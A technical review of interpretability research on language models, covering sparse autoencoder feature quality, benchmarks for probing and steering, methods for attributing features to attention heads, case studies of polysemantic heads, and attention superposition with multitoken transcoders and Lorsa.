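Full masking was unusually selective here, but for parts of speech the same SAE had a selectivity of 0 with full masking and 0.302 with APP. Across 40 comparisons, SAE features gave more selective results than neurons 38 times with APP but only 19 times with full masking. The advantage of SAE features therefore depends on treating strong and weak activations differently, which would be unnecessary if each feature had only one meaning.

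### Feature splitting and absorption

Larger dictionaries often replace a broad feature with several narrow ones. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) give the example of a "scientist" feature that splits into features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. Each narrow feature can be both specific to and sensitive to its own person, but none is sensitive to scientists in general. Whether this is a fault depends on the level of detail the model itself uses.

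Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose one feature stands for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Both should be active on "short". But the SAE can activate one fewer feature by adding the "starts with S" direction to the "short" feature and leaving the general feature inactive. The general feature then seems to mark every word that starts with S, with "short" as an arbitrary exception. *A is for Absorption* (2024) documents such cases, in which the absorbing feature also has the causal effect on spelling expected of the general feature.

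*SAEBench* (2025) includes a test for both splitting and absorption. The test first trains a linear probe, a simple classifier, on labelled examples to find the residual stream direction for each initial letter. It then finds the SAE feature that best predicts the letter and adds more features as long as they improve the prediction. *Tree SAE* (2026) counts an added feature as evidence of splitting if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. Absorption occurs when the selected features fail to supply the letter's direction for a word and other features supply it instead.

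Tuning an SAE's sparsity reduces absorption but does not eliminate it, and none of the Gemma Scope SAEs in *A is for Absorption* identified first letters as well as a linear probe did. Tests of specificity cannot detect absorption, because the concept is still present whenever the general feature is active. Reading examples where the feature should be active but isn't, as Kissane and colleagues did for "board", can reveal absorption.

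### Features of random networks

Heap and colleagues asked whether interpretability scores depend on anything the language model has learned. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. As a control, they gave a trained model a new random vector for every token, so that a repeated token had a different input each time. They then scored 100 features from each SAE by fuzzing.

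In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in small models, which agrees with Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that the scores could be used to tell a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

Heap and colleagues found that the features of trained and random models differed in how widely their activations were spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if features became more abstract. It stayed low in random models, where most features responded to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE might describe a random network correctly, since such a network may preserve the sparse structure of language. The SAE's features can then be readable, and even mark a particular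 word, without the network having learned them.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the language model. Their baselines scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. The baselines scored 0.69 versus 0.72 on sparse probing, which predicts a concept from very few features, and 0.73 versus 0.72 on causal editing. A causal edit might replace some feature activations at "Paris" with those from "Tokyo", so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language.

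The closest matches came from the SAEs whose directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting values. This limit still leaves considerable room for learning. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its start can have a similarity of 0.6 to a concept direction perpendicular to that start, while two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. With fixed decoder directions, causal editing scores fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. With a fixed random encoder, only about 30% of features had interpretability scores above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the metrics, not of SAEs in general.

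### Probing against simple baselines

If features mark concepts, they should help a classifier detect those concepts, especially when labelled data are scarce. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline appeared on the front page. They used Gemma-2-9B and repeated the main tests on Llama-3.1-8B.

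For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activation differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on them. The baselines were five standard classifiers trained directly on the model's activations. To imitate a real user, they used validation data to choose the best method for each task, once with the SAE classifiers among the options and once without, and compared the two choices on new data.

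With plenty of data, the procedure chose an SAE classifier for only 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE classifiers as an option slightly lowered average performance. They also didn't improve average performance with as few as two training examples, with unbalanced classes, or with up to half the labels wrong. On eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language, SAE classifiers often did worse than logistic regression.

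These results weaken the case that SAE features are a better basis for detecting known concepts. The features may still mark concepts, because a classifier trained for one task can find a good direction even if the SAE has found one too.

High probing accuracy can also be misleading, because a unit can distinguish the examples in a test without being specific to the concept. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tested how well individual units detect 1,500 two-word phrases. Neurons scored 0.988 on average, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But the text that activated each selected neuron most almost never contained the target phrase. For features of transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to imitate an MLP layer, it contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases.

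### Steering benchmarks

Steering benchmarks measure how reliably a method brings a chosen concept into a model's responses. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer taken from the published labels of Gemma Scope features. A language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 gives 0.

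Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs were not competitive at steering or at detecting concepts. One of the best and simplest detectors was the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. This method uses labelled examples, whereas the SAE learns its directions without them.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reply that the poor steering results were partly due to the published labels. They relabelled features of Gemma-2-9B by matching activations to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept the 50 best matches for each site and chose a separate steering strength for each feature, whereas Wu and colleagues had used one strength for all. Steering then scored close to LoRA on AxBench, but still below prompting. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning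 that trains a small number of added weights.

The reply shows that some SAE features steer well, but not that a typical one does, because the researchers kept only the best matches. The comparison with LoRA is also uneven, because LoRA's score comes from the original concepts, while the new labels were simpler and improved prompting as well. A further filter for features with strong effects on the output made only a modest difference. This result is more informative because it links marking a concept to influencing the model. Features chosen mainly because they matched a tag also had the corresponding effect.

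### Concepts on curved surfaces

Some concepts may not fit a single direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied days, years, colours and temperatures in the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B. The activations for each concept lay along a curve or curved surface, which they call a manifold. Moving an activation gradually from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday" changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the shape seems to matter for behaviour.

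An SAE can represent a circle of days in different ways. The circle lies in a plane, so four directions (up, down, left and right) can reconstruct every day with at most two active at once, but none of them would stand for a particular day. The SAE can also use a separate feature for each part of the circle. These features are easier to interpret, but the order of the days is visible only when they are examined together.

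Bhalla and colleagues tested five sparse autoencoder (SAE) designs and found that the SAEs needed many more features to represent each manifold than the manifold had dimensions. The features also overlapped. For calendar years, some features responded to the last digit and others to the decade. Someone who looked at only one of these features could find a clear pattern and still miss the structure that the model uses.

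Bhalla and colleagues argue that this explains several negative results, including disagreement between training runs and the weak effects of steering with single features, which may push activations off the manifold. This explanation is plausible for ordered concepts such as dates, but it is less clear that it accounts for the AxBench results, since many AxBench concepts have no obvious order. Grouping features by how they activate together recovered manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias, but the researchers call this a workaround.

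### Features as units of computation

Shabalin and Piotrowski made the most direct comparison between learned features and a model's own parts. They examined 13 public transcoders and found many features that each closely matched a single MLP neuron, both in what activated them and in what they output. In late layers, these neuron-like features accounted for more than half of all activations.

They then compared how the transcoder and the original MLP respond to small changes in their input. The neuron-like features accounted for most of the agreement between the two. These features also reappeared far more often in separate training runs. In a transcoder with 32,000 features, about 94% of the neuron-like features had a match under another seed, compared with about 9% of the rest. Many of the other features were interpretable, but the evidence that the MLP computes with them was much weaker.

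The same test cannot be applied to attention. An MLP applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which makes neurons natural units, but the individual entries of $z$ are not natural units in this way. Evidence that attention computes with a learned direction must come from the heads that write it and from interventions on the direction.

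## Finding out which heads write which concepts

An SAE trained on $z_{cat}$ describes a whole attention layer, so researchers must then work out which heads each feature depends on. Kissane and colleagues did this in two ways. Weight-based head attribution compares the parts of a feature's direction that belong to different heads. Direct feature attribution calculates how much each head adds to the feature's activation on a particular text.

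Researchers usually name a head by its layer and its number within the layer, both counted from 0. Head 10.2 is therefore the third head in the eleventh layer.

### Weight-based head attribution

The decoder direction $d_i$ has one slice $d_i^h$ for each head $h$. A head's share of the feature is the norm of its slice divided by the sum of the norms:

$$\text{share}_i^h = \frac{\|d_i^h\|}{\sum_j \|d_i^j\|}$$

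In the invented two-head dictionary described earlier, the third feature has the direction $(-0.6, -0.8)$. Its slices have norms of 0.6 and 0.8, so the first head's share is 43% and the second head's is 57%.

The calculation uses only the dictionary, so it is fast enough to rank every feature for every head. Kissane and colleagues used it to select the induction candidates in GELU-2L described earlier, all of which had a share of at least 60% for head 1.6. When they replaced that head's output with its average, 443 of the 450 candidates that had passed the induction check stopped activating, so the shares had identified the right head.

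A threshold of 60% is strict, because small slices for many other heads add up. Suppose one of twelve heads has a slice with a norm of 0.9 and the other eleven slices have equal norms. The direction has length 1, so each of the others has a norm of about 0.13. The first head's share is then only 38%, although it accounts for 81% of the direction's squared length.

### Direct feature attribution

Direct feature attribution (DFA) uses the encoder. Before the biases and the ReLU, a feature's value is the dot product of its encoder direction $r_i$ with $z_{cat}$. This is a sum with one term per head, and each head's output is itself a weighted sum of value vectors. With the attention pattern held fixed, the value at position $q$ is therefore

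$$r_i^T z_{cat} = \sum_h (r_i^h)^T z_q^h = \sum_h \sum_{k \le q} A_{qk}^h \, (r_i^h)^T v_k^h$$

Each term on the right is the contribution of one head and one source position. For example, suppose the third feature's encoder direction equals its decoder direction and $z_{cat}$ is $(-1.2, -1.6)$. The first head contributes $-0.6 \times -1.2 = 0.72$ and the second contributes 1.28, for a total of 2. Suppose also that the first head's output comes from two positions, one with an attention weight of 0.75 and a value of −1.5, and the other with a weight of 0.25 and a value of −0.3. These positions contribute 0.675 and 0.045, so nearly all of the first head's 0.72 comes from the first position.

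Kissane and colleagues applied DFA to the "board" feature over 10 million tokens. Head 1.6 accounted for 94% of the variance in the feature's value. Earlier "board" tokens accounted for most of the variance, and for more than 99.9% of it when the activation was above 5. The head evidently copies "board" from earlier in the text, as the standard account of induction predicts. The feature for texts about pets also depends mainly on one head, which collects information from earlier words such as "dog" and "canine". The feature for questions starting with "Which" draws on several heads.

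Source positions also help distinguish features that are active on the same tokens. For example, induction features and duplicate-token features both respond to a repeated token. The largest contribution to an induction feature comes from the token after the earlier copy, while the largest contribution to a duplicate-token feature comes from the earlier copy itself.

DFA treats the attention pattern as given, so it shows what a head moved but not why the head attended where it did. Kissane and colleagues also extended the calculation backwards through earlier attention layers. Their tool cannot continue through an MLP, because an MLP's output is not a linear function of its input.

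### When the two methods disagree

Weight-based shares are fixed, whereas DFA changes with the input. The table shows the third feature at three tokens, and its weight-based shares are 43% and 57% at all three.

| $z_{cat}$ | First head adds | Second head adds | Feature's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1.2, −1.6) | 0.72 | 1.28 | 2 |
| (−2, 0) | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| (−3, 1) | 1.8 | −0.8 | 1 |

At the first token, the layer's output lies exactly along the feature's direction, yet DFA attributes 36% of the activation to the first head and 64% to the second. Each head's slice counts twice here, once in the encoder and once in the output, so its contribution is proportional to the square of its norm. At the second token, the first head contributes the whole activation. At the third, the second head's contribution is negative, which a share based on norms can never be.

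The methods can also disagree because the encoder and decoder differ. If two heads nearly always carry the same signal, the encoder can read it from one of them, but the decoder has to reconstruct both. DFA then points to one head, while the decoder weights point to both. DFA also leaves out the biases, so a head that adds a constant 5 at every token looks important even if a bias of −5 cancels it. Measuring each head's share of the variance, as Kissane and colleagues did for "board", avoids this problem.

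In GPT-2 Small, the weight-based ranking of a head's features mostly agreed with a ranking by share of variance, but the top features differed for a few heads, such as 8.5. Weight-based shares are a reasonable first filter, but a claim about a particular feature should also be supported by its activations.

Neither method includes the output matrix, so a head can have a large share of a feature and still add little to the residual stream. A later method avoids this problem by starting from features of the residual stream. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, calculate how much each head contributes to the link between a source feature $s$ in one layer and a target feature $t$ in the next. If the features have activations $a_s$ and $a_t$ and decoder directions $d_s$ and $d_t$, head $h$ contributes

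$$a_s a_t \, A_{ts}^h \, d_t^T W_O^h W_V^h d_s$$

where $A_{ts}^h$ is the attention from the target's position to the source's. This "head loading" covers the whole path from what the head reads to what it writes. It requires dictionaries for the residual stream in both layers, and it applies to one pair of features on one text.

### All 144 heads of GPT-2 Small

Kissane and colleagues used weight-based attribution to survey every head in GPT-2 Small:

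1. For each head, they ranked the features of its layer by the head's share and took the top ten.
2. For each feature, they looked at the texts that activated it most, a sample of weaker activations, the source positions with the largest contributions and the tokens that the feature made more likely.
3. They grouped the ten features by meaning and counted how many groups the head had.

One person inspected all 144 heads, mostly without knowing which ones earlier studies had described, and still found several known types, including induction heads, previous-token heads, duplicate-token heads and successor heads. Successor heads, which Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) had identified, advance an ordered sequence, for example from "Monday" to "Tuesday". This agreement with earlier studies is good evidence that the top features reflect what the heads do.

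Features became more abstract towards the middle of the model and less so at the end:

| Layers | Typical features | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Single tokens, pairs of tokens, some topics | The top six features of head 0.1 are all variants of "of" |
| 4–6 | Verbs, grammatical structures, induction | All ten features of head 4.11 fit a previous-token head |
| 7–9 | Reasons, comparisons, time and distance, specific concepts | Head 7.9 has phrases that give reasons, such as "just because" |
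| 10 | Physical properties, tense, hypothetical statements | Head 10.5 has phrases with "if", "would" and "until" |
| 11 | Grammatical adjustments, completions of common word pairs | Head 11.3 tracks context over long distances |

This is a change in emphasis, since the later layers also have simple features for single tokens and web addresses. Some heads were of new types, such as head 8.1, which seems to attend to earlier prepositions and copy them.

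For 14 heads, all ten features were closely related, so these heads may have only one role. Another 8 had one or two exceptions, 4 had exactly two groups of features, and the remaining 118 had no such simple description. The estimate that at least 90% of heads are polysemantic includes all heads except the first 14. If the exceptions in the 8 borderline heads are mistakes by the SAE or the annotator, the estimate falls to 85%.

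Ten features are too few to establish that a head has a single role. The dictionaries for most layers have 24,576 entries for 12 heads, or about 2,000 per head, so the survey covered roughly 0.5% of them. If a tenth of a head's features served another role, a random sample of ten would miss that role about 35% of the time. The survey instead took the ten features with the highest shares. A head's share of a feature doesn't reflect how often the feature is active, and one kind of feature may have higher shares than the others. Ranking by share also selects features that depend on a single head, so it misses whatever a head does together with other heads.

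Kissane and colleagues therefore treat unrelated features as evidence against a single role, and ten related features as only weak evidence for one, so they describe their 90% as a lower bound. But they acknowledge that they may have missed an abstract pattern connecting features that seemed unrelated, which would make the true figure lower.

A larger model also shows evidence of mixed behaviour. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) classifies the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B into twelve operations by the position of the attended token, such as the previous token or the one that induction would pick. It excludes attention sinks, the positions that heads attend to when they have nothing to move. For the median head, the most common operation received less than a quarter of the remaining attention. However, because the operations are defined by position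 rather than concept, a head that always finds the subject of the sentence could appear mixed, since it would attend over many distances.

### Checking head 10.2 without an SAE

A head could seem to have several roles only because the SAE assigned it unrelated features. Kissane and colleagues tested this for head 10.2, whose top features suggested two tasks. One is copying a digit from earlier in the text, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8". The other is completing web addresses, such as by filling in the random-looking characters after "pic.twitter.com/".

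The researchers wrote artificial texts for each task and ablated the heads of layer 10 one at a time. For both tasks, removing head 10.2 increased the prediction loss more than removing any other head in the layer. This test didn't use an SAE, so it independently supports the claim that the head takes part in both tasks. A third, unrelated task would have been a useful control, because head 10.2 might matter more than the layer's other heads on most kinds of text.

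The two roles would have been hard to find by ablation. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that removing a polysemantic head disrupts all its functions together, which shows that the head matters but not what it does. The researchers used the SAE features to decide which tasks to test.

### Long-prefix and short-prefix induction

Models often have several induction heads that seem to do the same thing. GPT-2 Small has two in layer 5, heads 5.1 and 5.5. Many of head 5.1's top features were active only when at least two tokens in a row matched an earlier passage. If a text contains "A B C" and later "A B", a long-prefix induction head attends to C because both A and B match, while a short-prefix head needs only B to match.

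Kissane and colleagues confirmed the difference with tests that did not use the SAE. They first measured each head's induction score on repeated random tokens. Head 5.1 scored below 0.3 with one matching token and above 0.7 with longer matches. Head 5.5 already scored about 0.7 with one matching token.

They then took real examples of long-prefix induction and replaced the earlier of the two matching tokens with a random one, so that "A B C … A B" became "A B C … X B". The average score of head 5.1 fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still scored 0.43.

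In ordinary text, head 5.1 also attended mostly to tokens with a long matching prefix, and head 5.5 mostly to tokens with a short one. Having both types could be useful, because it is hard to predict what comes next from a match on a common word such as "of", and easier from a longer match.

This is one of the clearest examples of an attention SAE leading to a discovery about heads. The idea came from the features, but the evidence for it does not depend on them. But it explains only this pair. An earlier study of a two-layer model found long-prefix induction in both of its induction heads, so induction heads do not always specialize this way.

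### HeadVis and a head with three roles

Researchers can also start from a head and look at what it does across ordinary text. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic tool for doing this and applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. A user picks a head with an extreme value on some measure, such as the induction score, and looks at its attention patterns on many texts. The tool can also break down individual cases into features. According to the documentation for Anthropic's published code, *headvis*, the tool draws examples from each tenth of a head's activation range, so users see weak activity as well as strong.

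In *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced HeadVis pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 open models on Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability data. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) rank heads by how far their outputs depart from the average for the same tokens, which gives another way to choose heads for inspection. Heads already known for learning from context rank highly, but the ranking does not identify which concepts the heads write.

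One of the heads that Luger and colleagues examined came from an earlier study of line breaks. In text with a fixed line width, a model has to predict a new line when the next word will not fit. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku does this partly by counting the characters between newlines. The line-width head helps with the count by attending from one newline to the previous one. HeadVis showed that it also does two other things:

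- It connects the parts of a year. The model receives 1776 as "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" back to "1".
- It connects the parts of long words. In "interpretability", it attends from "ability" back to "interpret".

Different tokens can produce similar activations, so three patterns of attention might still be one operation inside the head. Luger and colleagues checked this with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They applied it to the head's queries, keys and outputs for the pairs of tokens with the largest outputs. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in the queries, keys and outputs, and few of the examples they looked at fell outside these clusters.

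PCA can mislead, as the researchers acknowledge, because clusters may differ in ways that do not affect the attention scores, or behaviours may separate only in directions the analysis leaves out. A stricter test would split the head into three simpler ones and check whether together they reproduce the original. Nobody appears to have done this for the line-width head.

The description of the years role was also incomplete. The tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 in the same way, and individual examples suggested that the head handled all of them. When the researchers tried each year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. They don't explain the cut-off, which neither the attention patterns nor the features had revealed. Even a clearly identified role therefore needs testing on inputs chosen to find exceptions to its description.

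One head can have three roles without superposition because it can write in many directions. It could write years, words and line widths in three perpendicular directions, and later layers could then distinguish them using only this head's output. A neuron adds a multiple of one fixed direction to the residual stream, so if it has two meanings, later layers need other neurons to distinguish them. Luger and colleagues have not determined whether the line-width head uses perpendicular directions for its three roles.

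### The answer-selection head

Another head looked narrow at first but may have a single, broader role. Kamath and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. A small set of heads attended from the end of the prompt to the correct option and copied its letter. They attended to that option partly because of a "correct answer" feature there.

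Luger and colleagues looked at one of these heads on ordinary text and found no multiple-choice questions among the examples that activated it most. The head was also active when the model was classifying a text's sentiment or following a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, it seemed to find content that the model had marked as relevant and copy it to where the model was about to use it.

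The PCA showed one continuous cloud without clusters, which did not settle whether the head had one role or many. The features could not settle this directly either, because those involved in multiple-choice questions were never active together with those for sentiment. The researchers therefore passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key matrix and looked for other features that ended up nearby. They found features for other kinds of relevant content. These features are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the key matrix maps them close together, so the head responds to them similarly. When the researchers ran the same test on the line-width head's years role, they found only other features about years.

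Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the answer-selection head has a single role. They examined only a handful of cases, though, and do not have a description precise enough to check against every example.

The original explanation of multiple-choice answers may not apply to other models either. The LessWrong post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* rejects it for Llama 3 models. However, its author considered only the heads with the strongest direct effects, and acknowledges that correct-answer features could still work through indirect effects.

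### Why behaviour on one task misleads

When researchers study a head on one task, they see its behaviour only on the inputs they chose. Studying only line breaks would hide two unrelated roles of the line-width head, and the answer-selection head would seem more specialised than it is if researchers studied only multiple-choice questions. Kamath and colleagues warn that their labels describe what heads do on the prompt under study, and that they do not expect the heads to have only that role elsewhere.

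Narrow tasks can make a useful head look harmful. Several studies of GPT-2 Small had found that head 10.7 consistently pushed the model towards wrong answers. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) showed that on ordinary text the head mainly prevents unwarranted repetition. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends to the first "love" and makes that word less likely, which helps the model predict "war". On tasks where the right answer is a word from earlier in the text, the same mechanism makes the right answer less likely.

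The attention SAE for layer 10 later provided evidence that head 10.7 has the same role, since that head had the largest share of the features that make the model less likely to repeat a word.

### How abstract a description may be

Whether a head counts as monosemantic depends partly on how general a description of its role can be. The top ten features of head 5.10 in GPT-2 Small all track the context and make related words more likely, but some of the contexts are unrelated to one another. Kissane and colleagues classed the head as polysemantic but noted that it could equally count as a general "context" head with one role.

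The dictionary affects this choice too. An SAE feature writes along a single direction, so a head that copies any token needs a separate feature for each token it can copy. As Luger and colleagues note, this splits operations such as induction and succession into many features, although each operation might be better understood as one behaviour. The number of features attributed to a head is therefore a poor measure of how many roles it has. An induction head with ten features for ten tokens counts as having one role only because the annotator grouped them under "induction".

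If descriptions of heads could be arbitrarily abstract, every head would count as monosemantic, because "moves information from earlier tokens" describes them all. Such a description is sensitive but not specific.

One remedy is to require a description precise enough to replace the head. McDougall and colleagues did this for head 10.7. At each position, they kept the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part that made those tokens less likely. They replaced the rest with averages. This preserved 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions, so copy suppression is its main role, but almost a quarter of the effect remains unexplained. A vaguer description, such as "corrects overconfident predictions", could not have been tested this way.

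## Concepts computed by several heads together

McDougall and colleagues could describe head 10.7 precisely enough to replace it because the head performs most of its function alone. Other functions may be divided among heads. For example, several heads contribute to the feature for questions starting with "Which". Attention superposition is the hypothesis that models spread one attention function over several heads while each head serves several functions. If so, a layer could perform more functions than it has heads, much as the residual stream may hold more concepts than it has dimensions.

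### Five functions in two heads

Jermyn, Olah and Conerly (2024), in an issue of *Circuits Updates*, built a toy model to see whether training produces this arrangement:

1. They created five "true" heads, one per function, with random OV matrices $W_1$ to $W_5$ in which most entries are zero.
2. For each example, they filled the residual stream at several tokens with random numbers and gave each true head a random attention pattern, also mostly zeros.
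3. They added up the outputs of the five heads and applied a ReLU. This was the target.
4. A smaller model received the five patterns and learned a matrix that mixes them into two. It used the same matrix to mix the five OV matrices into two, applied the resulting two heads, and finished with a ReLU.

Let $m_i$ be the pair of numbers that gives function $i$'s weight in each of the two heads. Before the ReLU, the two heads together produce

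$$\sum_{i,j} (m_i^T m_j) \sum_k A^i_{qk} W_j x_k$$

The terms with $i = j$ are the five functions. In every other term, the attention pattern of one function moves the information that belongs to another. Overlapping concept directions interfere in the same way, and in both cases the strength depends on a dot product. If the five pairs $m_i$ had length 1 and were evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours would interfere with strength 0.31 and non-neighbours with strength −0.81.

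After training, the five pairs formed a geometric arrangement that strongly resembled those in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Superposition usually did not appear when the OV matrices were dense, probably because a misdirected term then disturbs nearly all entries of the output, rather than the few it disturbs when the matrix is sparse.

The toy model is given its attention patterns and can mix them with negative weights, whereas a real head has to compute its pattern from queries and keys, and a softmax never gives a negative weight. The experiment therefore shows that sharing heads can help, but not that a language model can form the patterns this requires.

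*Gated Attention Blocks* describes an earlier test task based on skip trigrams, such as "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", in which several destination tokens attend fully to the same source token. A single head confuses the endings of these two phrases, so a model benefits from combining heads.

### What the hypothesis predicts

In a real model with attention superposition, removing one head should weaken several functions without eliminating any of them. A single head's attention pattern could also be misleading, because it would mix the patterns that unrelated functions require. A dictionary whose features can span several heads should need fewer active features than one that ties each feature to a single head.

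*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists existing observations that fit the hypothesis, but most of them have other explanations. Successor heads also complete acronyms and copy tokens, but like the line-width head, they could have several roles without superposition. The paper also cites the survey of GPT-2 Small as a failure to interpret more than 90% of heads, but the survey's figure was for heads with several unrelated roles.

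SAE features that draw on several heads are closer to what the hypothesis predicts. OpenMOSS found an early example in 2024 in Othello-GPT, a transformer that predicts Othello moves, according to the documentation of its *Llamascopium*.

### Multitoken transcoders

An SAE on $z_{cat}$ sees only what arrives at a position. In 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, introduced the multitoken transcoder (MTC), which also models where the information came from. It takes the residual stream at every token before a layer and predicts what the attention layer adds, or the whole residual stream after the layer. For each feature $i$, it has three parts:

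1. An encoder works like that of an SAE and gives the feature an activation $f_i(k)$ at each source position $k$.
2. A list of fixed weights $c_i^h$, one per head, combines the original heads' attention patterns into a pattern for this feature alone. The feature's strength at position $q$ is then
$$g_i(q) = \sum_k \Big(\sum_h c_i^h A^h_{qk}\Big) f_i(k)$$
3. A decoder adds $g_i(q)$ times the feature's output direction at position $q$.

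Jermyn and colleagues call the weights a head loading vector. These weights are the same on every text, whereas the head loadings of Kamath and colleagues apply to one pair of features on one text. They can also be negative, which lets heads do together what none of them does alone. Suppose one head attends to two earlier positions with attention weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and another does so with 0.2 and 0.8. If the head loading vector gives the first head a weight of 2 and the second a weight of −1, their combined attention is 1 and 0. A feature with strengths of 3 and 5 at the two positions would then arrive with a strength of 3, from the first position only.

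The MTC also has an extra pattern in which each token attends only to itself. This lets a feature act like an MLP or combine MLP-like computation with moving information between tokens.

Jermyn and colleagues trained MTCs with 100,000 features on an 18-layer transformer. One feature attends to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s. Another tracks negative sentiment that the text is about to negate, and its output changes sign after the negation. Many features attend positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, perhaps to detect a change between them.

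Induction features relied mainly on known induction heads, and several often had nearly identical head loadings. Grouping features by these loadings also produced clusters for delimiters, induction in computer code, and position within a sentence. Cluster sizes followed a smooth power law at every level of detail the researchers tried, so attention functions apparently do not fall into narrow and broad types. The researchers had expected many small clusters, for skip trigrams that move one direction, and a few large ones, for induction that copies a lot of information.

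Jermyn and colleagues also tested whether it helps to learn jointly what moves and where it moves. For comparison, they trained an encoder purely as an SAE and added a separate decoder to move its features through single heads. These features were harder to interpret than those of ordinary MTCs. Reconstruction was somewhat better than with single-head MTCs when very few features were active, but similar or worse otherwise. They conclude that what moves and where it moves are probably linked, and that the two should be studied together.

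### Limiting features to one head or one layer

Jermyn and colleagues tested attention superposition directly by training a second kind of MTC in which each feature could use only one head. At the same reconstruction error, the restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features. Its features also looked worse and more often attended between tokens that seemed unrelated.

They treat this as moderate evidence, and part of the gap could simply come from heads duplicating each other. If two heads both copy "board", the restricted MTC needs two features where the ordinary one needs one, even if neither head does anything else. Duplication alone could therefore double the L0. The test supports the claim that functions extend over several heads, but it doesn't establish that a layer has more functions than heads.

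To study functions that extend over several layers, Jermyn and colleagues used attention value SAEs, which reconstruct the value vectors of many heads placed side by side. They trained one SAE on layers 4 and 10 together and one on each layer separately, choosing these layers because they had the clearest induction heads. The joint SAE had about half as many active features as the two separate ones combined, at the same error. They call this significant evidence of representations that extend across layers.

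However, heads can share a representation without computing it together. If the residual stream encodes that a text is French at both layers, value vectors in both layers may carry this information. The concept then adds two to the combined L0 of separate SAEs but only one to the L0 of a joint SAE. If every concept persisted like this, a joint SAE would have exactly half the L0 even if no heads computed anything together.

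The way they combined the errors may also favour the joint SAE. They added the normalised errors of the two separate SAEs and divided by $\sqrt{2}$. Under the usual definition of normalised error, two SAEs with errors of 0.2 each would get a combined error of 0.28, while a joint SAE equally accurate on both layers would get 0.2.

Jermyn and colleagues ask readers to treat all these results like preliminary findings that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

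### Lorsa

An MTC borrows its attention patterns from the original heads. A more ambitious approach is to train a new attention layer, with many simple heads, to imitate the old one. Jermyn and colleagues tried this first, with a penalty on each new head of the form

$$\big(\|W_{QK}\|_* \, \|W_{OV}\|_*\big)^\beta, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} < \beta < 1$$

where $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ are the matrices of the head's two circuits and $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The limits on $\beta$ determine which functions stay together. Suppose a head implements two unrelated skip trigrams, each of which needs one direction of strength 1 in each circuit. Both norms are then 2, and the penalty is $4^\beta$. Two separate heads would cost 1 each, which is less if $\beta > 1/2$. An induction function that matches $N$ directions and copies $M$ costs $(NM)^\beta$ in one head. Splitting it into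 $M$ heads costs $M N^\beta$, which is more if $\beta < 1$.

Some of the new heads performed induction or implemented particular skip trigrams, but the results were messy. The researchers blamed training difficulties and thought the approach could probably work, though not easily.

Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), the method of He and colleagues, makes such a layer practical with a few strong restrictions. If small head $h$ reads along $w_v^h$ and writes along $w_o^h$, its output at position $q$ is $w_o^h$ times a single number:

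$$z_q^h = \sum_k A^h_{qk} \, (w_v^h)^T x_k$$

At each token, Lorsa keeps only the $K$ heads with the largest $z_q^h$ and sums their outputs $z_q^h w_o^h$. Training minimises the squared difference between this sum and the original layer's output.

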